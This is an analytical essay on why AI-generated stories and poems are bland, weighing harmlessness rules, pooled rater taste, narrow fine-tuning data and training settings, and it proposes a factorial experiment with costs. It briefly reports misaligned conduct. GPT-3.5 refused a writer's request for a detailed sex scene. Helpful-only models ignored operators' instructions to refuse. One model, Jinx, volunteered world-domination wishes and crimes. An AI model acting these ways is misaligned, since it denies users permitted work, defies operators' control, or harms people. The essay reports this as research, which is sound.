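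Writers made similar complaints about GPT-3.5 in 2023, when 17 students from American creative-writing programmes wrote stories with its help. Several objected that it kept supplying happy endings or lessons. One was writing about friends who put on an art exhibition, and the model proposed that the friends overcome their differences and create something they all cherish. The student asked for something more cynical. The student also asked for more detail in a sex scene, and the model refused on the grounds that it might offend readers. The refusal plainly came from a content rule. The happy ending is harder to explain that way, because a failed art exhibition is not harmful.

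### What a model without harmlessness training can show

One apparent solution is to compare an ordinary chat model with a helpful-only version, which developers train to comply with every request, however harmful. Researchers use such versions to test how dangerous a model's abilities are. If the helpful-only version wrote many more tragedies from the same prompts, harmlessness training would seem to explain the difference.

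Helpful-only models can differ from the originals in more than their harmlessness training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* covers helpful-only versions of three Claude models and two models based on Qwen, an open model family. Responses from one of the Qwen versions, Jinx, sometimes included wishes for world domination or suggestions of crimes that users hadn't asked for. A dark story from Jinx might reflect this hostile character more than any freedom from rules about fiction.

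Helpful-only models can also be colder than ordinary chat models. The researchers had users mention a bereavement or a break-up and then ask about something else. Ordinary chat models nearly always offered sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. Telling a helpful-only model to be compassionate only partly restored its sympathy. A colder model may write fewer reconciliations, but that wouldn't show that a harmlessness rule had required them.

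Most of the helpful-only versions also kept helping with harmful requests when an operator explicitly told them to refuse, although they could follow other instructions. This would complicate an experiment with fiction, because researchers would want both versions to respond in the same way to directions about tone or audience.

Finding no difference between the two versions would also be hard to interpret. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests, and often expressed regret when users questioned it about a harmful answer. If its stories still ended happily, the cause could be leftover harmlessness training, or it could be raters' taste, since a model that has learned to stop refusing may keep everything else it learned from raters.

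Starting from a base model doesn't fully solve the problem. After training only on harmless mathematics conversations, some base models followed instructions on other subjects but often refused harmful requests. They must have learned to refuse during pretraining, so a model can be cautious even if its developer never gave it a harmlessness rule.

Some of these side effects diminished when the researchers also taught models a consistent helpful-only character, using a written description of it. These models showed less hostility and regret, and more often obeyed instructions to refuse. The researchers also trained control models on the same amount of harmless data, and these neither became hostile nor complied with many more harmful requests. A comparison of stories would need a similar control to show that any change came from removing harmlessness and not from additional training. Varying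 the raters' guidelines from the start of preference training would be a cleaner test.

### Which complaints can the rules explain?

Harmlessness rules plausibly explain why AI-generated fiction and poetry avoid content that the rules mention, such as sex, gore and abuse. They explain the shortage of unhappy endings less well, and the lack of a strong style least well. A rater has no reason to call an experimental monologue without punctuation harmful, even if a reader might hate it.

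Harmlessness rules also do little to explain low diversity on harmless prompts. Suppose the reference model writes each of the four stories 25% of the time, and all four have the same score. A rule then lowers the scores of the horror story and the satire by one point each. At β = 0.1, those two almost disappear, and the monologue and the gentle tale rise to about 50% each. Neither permitted story becomes more likely than the other, because the rule leaves their scores equal.

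The rules could narrow the output further if judges lowered a story's score slightly for every sign of conflict. The story with the least conflict would then score highest, and a small β would make it dominate the output even when all the stories were harmless. Prompts on forbidden subjects are another exception, because ten refusals to write a torture scene will be nearly identical. But neither effect explains why the models in Parikh's test nearly always named the same tree.

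The same goes for most of the stock style, including the name Elara and the rhymed quatrains. Moralizing endings may be a partial exception, because a model that learned to add warnings to risky answers could carry the habit into fiction and end each story with a lesson.

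## How much is settled before any rater is asked?

Neither harmlessness rules nor averaged tastes explain habits such as the name Elara. These habits could come from the texts a model learned from before anyone compared two of its answers. In both Parikh's one-word test and the poem figures for Tulu 3, the largest loss of variety occurs during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the loss through another model in more detail.

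### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers published the training data and a version of the model from each stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions with about 7 billion parameters each, all descended from one base model. Think models learn to reason at length before answering, while Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks for correct answers. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

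The example answers differed too. For the Think line, two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote about 2.3 million of them. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT, then trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, and measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. They used the same sampling settings for every model. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

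| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The 38% for the Instruct line is a net loss. The line started from a model that had already narrowed, and the second round of SFT restored a median of 40% of the variety the Think model had lost. Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources, though they note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

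The story prompts came from r/WritingPrompts, and GPT-4.1 mini compared each model's stories with the base model's. The third column is the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct stories among the 16.

| Version | Distance between stories | Distinct stories | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
| Think after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
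| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

SFT accounts for 88% of the Think line's loss on stories and 78% of the Instruct line's. The wider range of sources raised the distance only from 0.240 to 0.276, and the two lines ended up almost equal. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects when a model loses variety more than how much it keeps.

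Readers probably didn't miss some of the lost variety. The base model's 16 stories may differ so much partly because some of them ignore the prompt or are incoherent. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers could separate the variety lost by removing wrong answers from the variety lost among right ones. The loss among right answers made up 83% of the drop on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% on one programming test. Stories can't be marked right or wrong, so we don't know the equivalent figure for fiction. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, but their stories were hardly better than the base model's, so they don't show that a model can write stories that are both good and varied.

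A length-adjusted measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to about 0.80 for the finished models. Someone who read a single story would therefore see more varied wording, and only someone who read several would notice how similar they were. Stopping the final Think model from reasoning before it wrote raised the distance between stories only from 0.199 to 0.245, so that reasoning explains little of the loss of variety between stories.

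### Human taste at second hand

No panel of readers supplied the preference pairs for Olmo 3's DPO stage. The Think line used about 200,000 pairs made by delta learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and treats the stronger model's answer as the winner. The Instruct line used about 260,000 pairs, including some that a GPT model had judged. Story diversity still fell in both lines, so a model can lose variety at this stage without anyone pooling new human judgments.

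Averaging could affect a model indirectly, through other models that write its training examples or judge its output. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human ratings. If those ratings made its stories mild, a model that imitates GPT-4 could become mild even if its developers never hired a rater. AI judges could also pass on pooled taste, since o4-mini predicted majority choices better than individual ones in Chung and colleagues' study. Even the 62% loss at SFT could therefore be a delayed effect of averaging, and the Olmo 3 experiment can't rule that out because finished chat models wrote so many of the examples.

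But the earliest chat models had no other chat model to imitate. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay, describes text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. Asked whether bugs are real, it kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving each next word a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while its base model spread its choices fairly evenly. It also continued a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot in almost the same way every time, with the narrator leaving just as the plot got going.

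The essay originally attributed the collapse to RLHF, even in its title. Its author later learned from several credible sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train this model, and added a correction. Many others had assumed the same, and nobody had contradicted the author in months of discussion. The case shows that a model can collapse without RLHF, but it doesn't rule out the raters' influence, because OpenAI had said that it trained these models on the same human feedback data, using a "similar but slightly different" method.

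### Does imitation have to narrow a model?

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. They measure the chance $C$ that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If $p$ is the distribution of answers in the population that supplies the examples and $q$ is the model's distribution, then

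$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

SFT reduces the KL divergence on the right, so a model that has learned its examples well can't be much less varied than the people or models that wrote them.

If human writers produce each of the four stories 25% of the time, two of their stories picked at random will match 25% of the time. If a model writes the gentle story 70% of the time and each bold story 10% of the time, two of its stories will match 52% of the time, about twice as often. Training the model on more stories by those writers should bring its rate down towards 25%.

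Skobelev and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On programming tasks, some models' solutions started out more varied than people's and also moved towards the human level. None of the tests used fiction. Two stories almost never match exactly, so researchers would need to measure how similar they are instead. Still, the result suggests that SFT narrows a model when the examples are narrow, as millions of answers from two related teacher models might well be.

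For fiction, the closest attempt to supply broader examples is *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026). They trained the base versions of two open models on 18 million tokens of human-written fiction. To restore the ability to follow instructions, they then added back part of the difference in weights between each base model and its chat version, choosing the proportion carefully to keep the variety gained from the fiction. They then used reinforcement learning to reward sets of stories that differed in genre, style, tone and names, so a sombre story could earn credit when the others for the same prompt were cheerful.

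The method raised diversity measures by more than 9% on average compared with the alternatives, without lowering overall quality. The reward for variety probably caused some of the gain, so this figure doesn't show how much human-written fiction would achieve alone.

### Elias and his lighthouse

Example texts can also explain some of the stock style. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) report in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* that current models, when given little direction, write about a small cast of characters, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. They searched the 78,958 stories that Olmo 3 saw after pretraining for 11 unusual words typical of these tales. About 3,053 stories, or 3.8%, contained at least one. Those stories are less than a millionth of all the documents Olmo 3 trained on, yet they disproportionately influence the fiction it writes.

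Elias is an uncommon name in literature, web text and even these later training stories, so the model isn't just reproducing what it saw most often. Some later step must have amplified a minority pattern, and a slight preference could have been enough. If the reference model wrote lighthouse stories 3.8% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would raise their share to half if they scored 0.32 points above the rest. A judge who chose the lighthouse story in 58% of comparisons would produce that lead.

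Hamilton and Mimno suggest testing whether training favours these stories because they are the safest ones available. A cautious judge would find little to object to in a story about a lonely man tending a lamp. If so, both explanations would apply, because the model would get Elias from the example texts and harmlessness training would make it more likely to use him. Their count doesn't isolate the SFT data, because it also includes the winning texts from preference pairs.

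Different companies' models have different stock characters. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that Gemini's concentration on the name Aris Thorne reached 93%. GPT models favoured Elara Voss but gave her no regular partner, whereas Claude and Gemini models tended to produce a fixed pair. The paper suggests that the amount and structure of the stories used in fine-tuning may explain the differences, but it doesn't trace the names to particular texts. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also found that the overused names vary with the model and the language, and that turning on step-by-step reasoning didn't change them.

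Readers' taste doesn't easily explain this variation. One company's raters would have to prefer Aris Thorne and another's Elara Voss, when most readers would accept either name. Separate collections of example stories could easily produce different character names.

### A million poems

Poems show the same mixture of patterns shared across models and patterns particular to one model. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.1 million English poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Models also wrote the 70,680 prompts, so that no single wording would shape the results.

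Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other favourites were specific to one model family. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Models from different families also wrote similar openings. For a haiku about prison, one model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and another with "Cold steel walls confine". Seven of the ten most common titles started with "The Weight of", and 11 models gave the title "The Weight of Light" to a total of 1,219 poems.

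The models could vary their language much more than they usually did. Even when Matthews and Hamilton counted only rhymes between lines at most two apart, each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all the models' rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. The most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of all the content words the models used, compared with 25% in the human poems.

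The contrast with human poets is probably overstated. The human collection has 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection contains many more words that appear only once or twice, so its top 1% includes more words and tends to cover a larger share of the text. The human poems also have a different mix of forms and subjects, and a publisher selected them.

The range of rhymes still counts against one simple explanation for the quatrains, that the models have memorised only a few rhymes. The models can produce others, but with very low probability. Because all 16 models had finished their training, the study can't show whether SFT, preference training or pretraining made the common rhymes so dominant.

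### What is already in the base model?

Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that the sameness goes back to pretraining. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models after each training stage that followed pretraining. For most requests, the average similarity between answers was above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and later stages raised it only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity between answers that expressed different ideas, so the small change after SFT is more informative than the 0.7 figure.

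To test whether examples could change a base model's preferences, they then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general instructions, plus 30 metaphors that avoided the five topics under study and the images they expected the model to use. When they asked for metaphors about the five topics, the model had a favourite image for four of them (time, nostalgia, doubt and language). The examples had taught it the form of the answer, but the choice of image seems to have come from pretraining. However, Claude wrote the example metaphors, so they may have reflected some of a chat model's style even without those images.

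The next experiment added one metaphor for each topic. The added image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers when it was the one the model already used most often, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth most common. A metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That holds for a single example, but their own results show that the model learned an implausible metaphor about time from five to seven copies. Elias appears in far more than seven training stories, so SFT could have introduced him rather than amplified an existing preference. The two studies may therefore describe different faults. A model's preference for the river may be latent after pretraining, while much of its stock cast may come from repetition in later examples.

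Fortier and colleagues also report that suitable prompts can make a base model's answers converge much as a chat model's do, without further training. The Olmo 3 base model's stories varied widely, but the two results may be compatible. A base model imitates many kinds of writer, so its answers may be varied by default and become uniform when the prompt leads it to write as an assistant would.

Raters may still influence pretraining, however. *The Ghost Couple* found chat models' stock names in fake testimonials on commercial websites. Web pages collected to train a new base model may therefore include text written by older chat models, which reflects their raters' preferences.

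### When every candidate is mild

Anything that narrows a model's output before preference training also limits which preferences raters can express. Suppose that after SFT a model writes the gentle tale 97% of the time and each of the three bold stories 1% of the time. A company draws two stories at random for each comparison and collects 10,000 comparisons. About 9,400 will be between two versions of the gentle tale. Only about 190 will pair the gentle tale with the horror story, and if a third of the raters are horror readers, they will judge about 65 of these.

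A separate reward model for horror readers would have to learn their taste mostly from those 65 judgments. Even if it succeeded, it would have few horror stories to reward in the next stage. If the chat model writes 16 stories for each prompt during training, about 85% of the batches will contain no horror. If SFT has made horror rarer still, the chat model may never write any during training.

Delta learning also restricts the choice, because the stronger model's text is always chosen over the weaker model's. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns mainly the difference between competent and incompetent writing. A bold story can be chosen only if the stronger model happened to write one.

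Using candidate texts from outside the model can help preserve variety. When Chung and colleagues trained models on people's Reddit stories, the wide range of stories seems to have preserved more variety than pooling the votes removed.

Adding bold stories from a weaker source could mislead the reward model, though. If the horror stories came from a base model and the gentle tales from a chat model, even horror readers might choose the gentle tales because they were better written. The reward model could then learn that readers dislike horror.

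## Which experiment would separate the causes?

Each suspected cause of blandness implies a change to training or sampling that should remove it. Because these changes should affect different complaints, one experiment could distinguish several causes. The table lists which complaints each change should reduce most and which it should not affect.

| Suspected cause | Change that should remove it | What should shrink | What should stay |
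|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling of different tastes | One reward model per taste group | Inoffensiveness | Low diversity and stock style within each model |
| Small β | A larger β | Low diversity | The kind of story that scores highest |
| Low temperature | Sampling at a temperature of 1 | Low diversity | Any story that dominates even at 1 |
| Typicality bias | Pairs that a base model finds equally likely | Low diversity and stock style | Differences between taste groups |
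| Liking for length | Pairs of equal length | Padding | Happy endings and similar plots |
| Hurry and agreement checks | Hourly pay and no check | Stock style, some inoffensiveness | Low diversity |
| Harmlessness rules | Guidelines that exempt fiction | Inoffensiveness | Elara, rhymed quatrains and similar plots |
| Narrow example texts | Stories by many human writers in SFT | Low diversity and stock style | Mild plots, if raters prefer them |

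The last column matters as much as the one before it. Suppose new guidelines tell raters to stop applying harmlessness rules to fiction. If the chat model then writes more unhappy endings but still names every heroine Elara, the result fits the prediction. If the names change too, the guidelines probably altered something else, such as which raters stayed in the job.

A larger β could make the stories more varied and less mannered simply by making them less competent, so researchers would also have to measure quality.

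### Pooled readers against taste groups

To test pooling, researchers would first have to find groups of readers with similar tastes. They could ask a few hundred people to compare the same pairs of stories, show them some pairs twice, and group together readers who rank the stories similarly. Demographic groups would be a poor substitute, since most of the disagreement in Ali and colleagues' experiment was within them. If readers agree with their own earlier choices no more often than with other people's, the researchers could stop, because there would be no stable differences in taste for pooling to average away.

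Otherwise, the readers would then judge new pairs of stories. Some readers would have been grouped together partly because they agreed by chance in the first judgments, so reusing those judgments would make chance agreement look like shared taste. Every group would judge the same candidate stories for the same prompts. The candidates should include bold and mild stories of similar quality.

With three taste groups, the researchers would train seven reward models, all on the same number of labels:

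- one on labels drawn equally from the three groups
- three on the labels of a single group each
- three on the labels of a single group each, with random error added

Pooling readers' labels can change which story wins most often, and it also makes the labels less consistent. A reward model learns less from inconsistent labels and may rely on easily detected features, such as length. A taste group's own reward model could therefore do better just because its labels were more consistent. The models with added error control for this, because random error makes one group's labels as inconsistent as the pool's without changing which story most of them favour.

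Let $A_{\text{pool}}$ be the rate at which two random readers from the pool agree about a pair, and $A_{\text{group}}$ the rate for two readers from the same taste group. To bring the group's agreement down to the pool's, the researchers should reverse each of its labels with probability

$$f=\frac12\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{2A_{\text{pool}}-1}{2A_{\text{group}}-1}}\right).$$

In the four-story example, horror readers disagree only about the satire and the monologue, so two of them agree on 91.7% of judgments, while two readers from the whole pool agree on 52.8%. The formula gives an error rate of 37%. At that rate, the horror story still wins 63% of its comparisons and scores highest, whereas pooled labels put the gentle tale first. Real readers' labels would need less added error, because real readers within a taste group agree less often. If two readers from the pool agree on 57% of pairs, as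 in Chung and colleagues' study, and two from the same taste group agree on 70%, the error rate is 20%.

One common statistical model of raters assumes that they differ only in how much random error they make. It gives each rater one consistency score, which Liu and colleagues point out is the same in every context. Such a model would treat a horror reader among readers who prefer gentle tales as careless, even if she never contradicted herself. Comparing the pooled reward model with the ones that have added error would show whether this assumption is good enough for fiction.

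### Keeping the distance equal

Each reward model then trains a chat model. Using the same β for all of them would be misleading, because readers who agree with each other produce larger leads. In the four-story example, with equal starting shares and β = 1, the gentle tale gets 40% of the pooled model's output, while the horror story gets 86% of the horror readers' model's output if they choose it 19 times out of 20. The horror readers' chat model would look much less diverse, but only because training had moved it further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.84 instead of 0.05. Raising β to about 4.2 for the horror readers' model would lower the horror story's share to 40% and put both models equally far from the reference model.

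Researchers can train each version at several values of β and plot the results against the KL divergence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses such a plot to compare two training algorithms on summaries and chatbot answers. For fiction, the vertical axis would show how much readers like the stories or the share of unhappy endings, and researchers would compare the versions at the same KL divergence.

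The experiment must also control the number of training steps. In the closest precedent, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of three chat models to choose one side in everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They tested the models on new questions throughout training. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions early in their first pass through the training data. Longer training and a weaker KL penalty both made the models harder to steer back to the other side. (Their β is inverted relative to ours, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.) In some RLHF runs, they also reversed the labels on 25% or 45% of the training questions, which is close to the added error proposed here. But their labels followed a fixed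 rule, and they never pooled readers with different tastes, so their experiment doesn't test the pooling explanation.

Comparing the models at equal distance removes a real effect of pooling. Inconsistent labels make a reward model less confident, and a less confident reward model moves a chat model less. Researchers should therefore also report the comparison at equal β, which shows what a developer would get by changing only the reward model. The comparison at equal distance shows how much of the effect comes from a different ranking of stories.

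### Liking and diversity need separate scores

To measure liking, readers would compare stories from their own group's chat model with stories from the pooled model and from the other groups' models, without knowing which was which. If horror readers and satire readers both preferred the horror group's stories to the pooled model's, those stories might just be better. If pooling is to blame, each group should prefer its own model's stories and dislike those from the other groups' models.

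The experiment has to measure diversity within each chat model separately. If each group's chat model had collapsed completely, so that one always wrote the same horror story, another the same satire and the third the same monologue, each model's outputs would have a Vendi score of 1. Pooling the three sets would give a score of 3, though no model had become more varied. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* recommends answering each request with a model drawn at random from such a mixture to maintain diversity across a population. That may make a good product, but the pooled score is not evidence about causes, because mixing any three different models would raise it.

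Researchers should also record what each model writes when asked for a dark story. Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default behaviour from its ability to take another view on request, and found that one-sided training damaged both. When a model failed to take the other side, it usually could no longer recognise which answer expressed that side. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left most of the default in place. Users can get around a chat model's habit of writing gentle tales by asking for horror, but only if the model can still write horror well.

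The most likely results of the core test, at equal distance, have different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Models for single groups are bolder than the pooled one, with or without added error, and each group prefers its own | Pooling different tastes makes stories mild |
| Only the models without added error are bolder | Inconsistent labels make stories mild |
| All groups prefer the same model | The models differ in quality, not in taste |
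| All the models are equally mild | The cause is something that the groups share, such as guidelines or example texts |

Even if every model stayed mild, it would still be worth knowing whether readers mind. Dierking and colleagues propose a training method that lets the developer set how often each perspective appears across a model's answers. A language model classifies the answers, and training maximises the reward while keeping the mix close to the target. Researchers could use this method with a target of 24% of plots ending in decline, about the share in the films that Tian and colleagues studied, and ask readers whether they liked these stories more than the mild ones. That would measure how much inoffensiveness reduces readers' enjoyment, whatever caused it.

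### Six factors at once

The core test changes only the reward model's training data. To compare the effect of pooling readers' tastes with other possible causes, researchers would also have to change other parts of the process, separately and in combination.

| Factor | Usual setting | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Pooled readers | One taste group |
| β | Small enough to reach a set large distance | Large enough to stay within a set small distance |
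| Guidelines | Harmlessness rules apply to fiction | Raters judge fiction only as readers |
| Rater type and pay | Crowdworkers, paid per task, with an agreement check | Experienced readers, paid by the hour, with no check |
| Pairs | Any lengths | Lengths within 5% of each other |
| SFT examples | Written by one chat model | Written by many people |

The same β has different effects with different reward models, so the experiment defines β by distance. It also combines rater type and pay into one factor to keep costs down, so a difference between that factor's two settings could come from expertise, hurry or the agreement check. If the combined factor turned out to matter, a smaller follow-up could separate these causes.

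All the candidate stories should come from a fixed collection that doesn't depend on the SFT examples. Otherwise, changing the SFT examples would also change what raters see. But with a fixed collection, the experiment would miss one way narrow SFT examples can do harm, which is by leaving raters only mild stories to choose from.

Six factors with two settings each give $2^6=64$ combinations. In half of them, the reward model serves a single taste group, so with three groups each of those combinations needs three chat models. The other half need one each, so the full design needs 32 + 96 = 128 chat models. A fractional design uses a carefully chosen subset of the 64 combinations. Minitab's *available 2 level factorial designs*, a reference table from a statistics software company, lists a standard 16-run design for six factors, which would need 32 chat models here.

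A smaller design takes less work but leaves some effects indistinguishable. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes an experiment on the stability of a chemical product that varied acid, catalyst, temperature and monomer (a chemical ingredient) in eight runs instead of 16. The chemists could estimate the effect of each factor, but they could not tell whether an unusual combined effect came from acid and catalyst or from temperature and monomer.

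The same thing happens with 16 runs and six factors. If each usual setting counts as +1 and each changed setting as −1, one suitable design keeps only the combinations in which two products equal +1: reward model × β × guidelines × length, and β × guidelines × rater type × SFT examples. Because the first product is +1, reward model × β always equals guidelines × length, so no analysis of these 16 runs can separate those two interactions.

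NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, gives the number of two-way interactions among $k$ factors as $k(k-1)/2$. For six factors that is 15. Sixteen runs can supply only 16 independent estimates, and the overall average and the six main effects use up seven of them. In this design, seven more have to cover all 15 two-way interactions. Each row of the following table lists interactions that the design can't tell apart:

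| Interaction | Confused with |
|---|---|
| Reward model and β | Guidelines and length |
| Reward model and guidelines | β and length |
| Reward model and rater type | Length and SFT examples |
| Reward model and length | β and guidelines; rater type and SFT examples |
| Reward model and SFT examples | Rater type and length |
| β and rater type | Guidelines and SFT examples |
| β and SFT examples | Guidelines and rater type |

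The interaction between pooling and β is the most interesting, because a small β magnifies whatever lead pooling creates. It shares the first row with an interaction that is probably small, because there is little reason to expect harmlessness rules to work differently on pairs of equal length. Researchers could therefore reasonably attribute a large effect in that row to pooling and β. Large effects in several other rows would be harder to attribute. For example, the last row mixes two plausible interactions, since guidelines might affect experienced readers less than crowdworkers, and β might magnify the effect of narrow SFT examples.

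Researchers who cared mostly about pooling could pick a different 16 combinations. *Fractional factorial designs*, a set of course notes, describes choosing an unusual design when one factor and its interactions are likely to matter most. For these six factors, one such design separates all of pooling's two-way interactions from the others, but it confounds the main effects of the remaining factors with interactions between those factors. It would therefore be a poor choice for anyone who also wants to compare pooling with the other causes.

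The better compromise is 32 runs, or 64 chat models. Minitab's table lists this design at a higher resolution, so each two-way interaction is confused only with interactions among four factors, which are likely to be small. The table also shows that 16 runs can handle up to eight factors without confusing main effects with two-way interactions, so the experiment could include typicality bias as a seventh factor, using pairs to which a base model assigns equal probability.

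Researchers can change the temperature without retraining a model, so it doesn't belong in the design. They can sample every finished model at, say, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, and measure diversity and quality at each setting. They shouldn't mix the settings, because some of the variety would then come from the settings. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) trained chat models for novelty, surprise and diversity, then tested them with a mix of temperatures and other sampling settings among the 16 answers to each prompt. That is a fair way to see what a model can produce, but it has this problem.

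### Why the shares need not add up

Even a perfect experiment might not support a claim like "pooling causes 30% of the blandness". Suppose readers rate a chat model's stories out of 100. Starting from a model with neither cause, pooling alone lowers the rating by 5 points, a small β alone lowers it by 30, and both together lower it by 60. The separate losses add up to only 35 points, and the other 25 appear only when both causes are present.

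The formula for ideal training explains why such an interaction is likely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) considers two possible outputs and shows that the trained model writes each with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of raters who prefer it. If the two start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the gentle one, its share of the output is 60% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. If raters split evenly, its share is 50% at either value. Pooling affects $p$ and β is in the exponent, so the effect of each depends on the other.

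How much of the 60 points to blame on pooling then depends on which cause comes first. Adding pooling to a model with neither cause costs 5 points. Adding it to a model that already has a small β takes the loss from 30 to 60, so it costs 30. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, averages a cause's contribution over every possible order:

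| Cause | Added first | Added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 5 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Small β | 30 | 55 | 42.5 |

The Shapley values add up to 60, as they always must. Each is the cause's effect alone plus half of the 25-point interaction, so for pooling, 5 + 12.5 = 17.5. With $n$ causes, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

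where $S$ runs over every set of causes that doesn't include cause $i$, and $v(S)$ is the loss when only the causes in $S$ are present. Six causes can come in 720 orders, and the exact calculation needs the loss for all 64 combinations. If interactions among three or more causes are negligible, a cause's Shapley value is again its effect alone plus half of each two-way interaction. The 32-run design would then be enough. The 16-run design wouldn't, because it can't separate all the two-way interactions.

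The Shapley value is a fair way to divide the blame among causes, but it's often the wrong number for a decision. A developer who trains a separate reward model for each taste group would gain 30 points if she uses a small β, but only 5 if she has already raised it. The Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 17.5 points, which she wouldn't observe in either case.

Part of an interaction can also come from the scale used to measure the effects. Suppose the horror story and the gentle tale are equally likely at first, and each of two causes doubles the gentle tale's odds. Either cause alone raises its share from 50% to 67%, and both together raise it to 80%, so the second cause seems to add 13 points instead of 17. In log odds, each cause adds 0.69, whichever comes first. Researchers who count unhappy endings should therefore analyse the log odds and convert them to shares at the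 end. This won't remove interactions with β, which divides every lead in score and so changes the size of every other cause's effect on either scale.

### How many readers and labels?

Chung and colleagues paid each reader $100 for a survey and 100 comparisons of short passages, or about a dollar per comparison. Reading two 500-word stories would take longer, about four minutes, so at $20 an hour each comparison would cost about $1.50.

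The number of labels a reward model needs for one taste group is hard to estimate. In Chung and colleagues' study, models of a single reader were right about 70% of the time (probably inflated) after training on 15 labels, and were still improving at 90 labels. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons, and Li and colleagues collected more than 4,000 from screenwriters. About 4,000 labels per reward model seems a reasonable guess.

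The core test could start with 240 readers who each judge 50 pairs, giving 12,000 labels from which to identify the taste groups. If three groups of 60 emerge, each of those 180 readers could judge another 70 pairs, which adds 12,600 labels, or 4,200 per group. The pooled reward model could be trained on 1,400 of these labels from each group, so it would need no new ones. The same 180 readers could then each compare 40 pairs of stories by the trained models, for another 7,200 labels. The whole test would take 31,800 labels and cost about $48,000.

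If half of those last comparisons are between a group's own model and the pooled one, and readers' true rates of preferring their own group's model have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average rate would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points. With half as many readers each judging twice as many pairs, the number of labels would stay the same but the margin would grow to 2.6 points. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, a note on the design of psychology experiments, likewise concludes that adding participants increases statistical power the most.

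Adding readers doesn't reduce the error from using too few prompts. If the result varies between prompts with the same standard deviation, 20 prompts add a margin of error of about 4.4 points, and 200 add about 1.4. Each setup also needs several training runs because chance can affect the outcome. GX-Chen and colleagues' models, for example, settled on 1 or 2 depending partly on the random seed. Training on each of the seven reward models at four values of β, with three random seeds, would take 84 runs, which a university group could easily afford with a small open model.

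The six-factor experiment needs far more labels. There are two sets of guidelines, two types of rater and two ways of choosing pairs, so raters must produce eight sets of labels, each with 12,600 from the three taste groups. Finding the groups separately for each type of rater and set of guidelines takes another 48,000. With 7,200 final comparisons by the core test's readers, the total is 156,000 labels, which would cost about $234,000 before any extra pay for experienced readers. Testing 16 combinations instead of 64 hardly changes this total, because both designs use all eight sets of labels. It saves mainly on training chat models.

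### Cheaper versions

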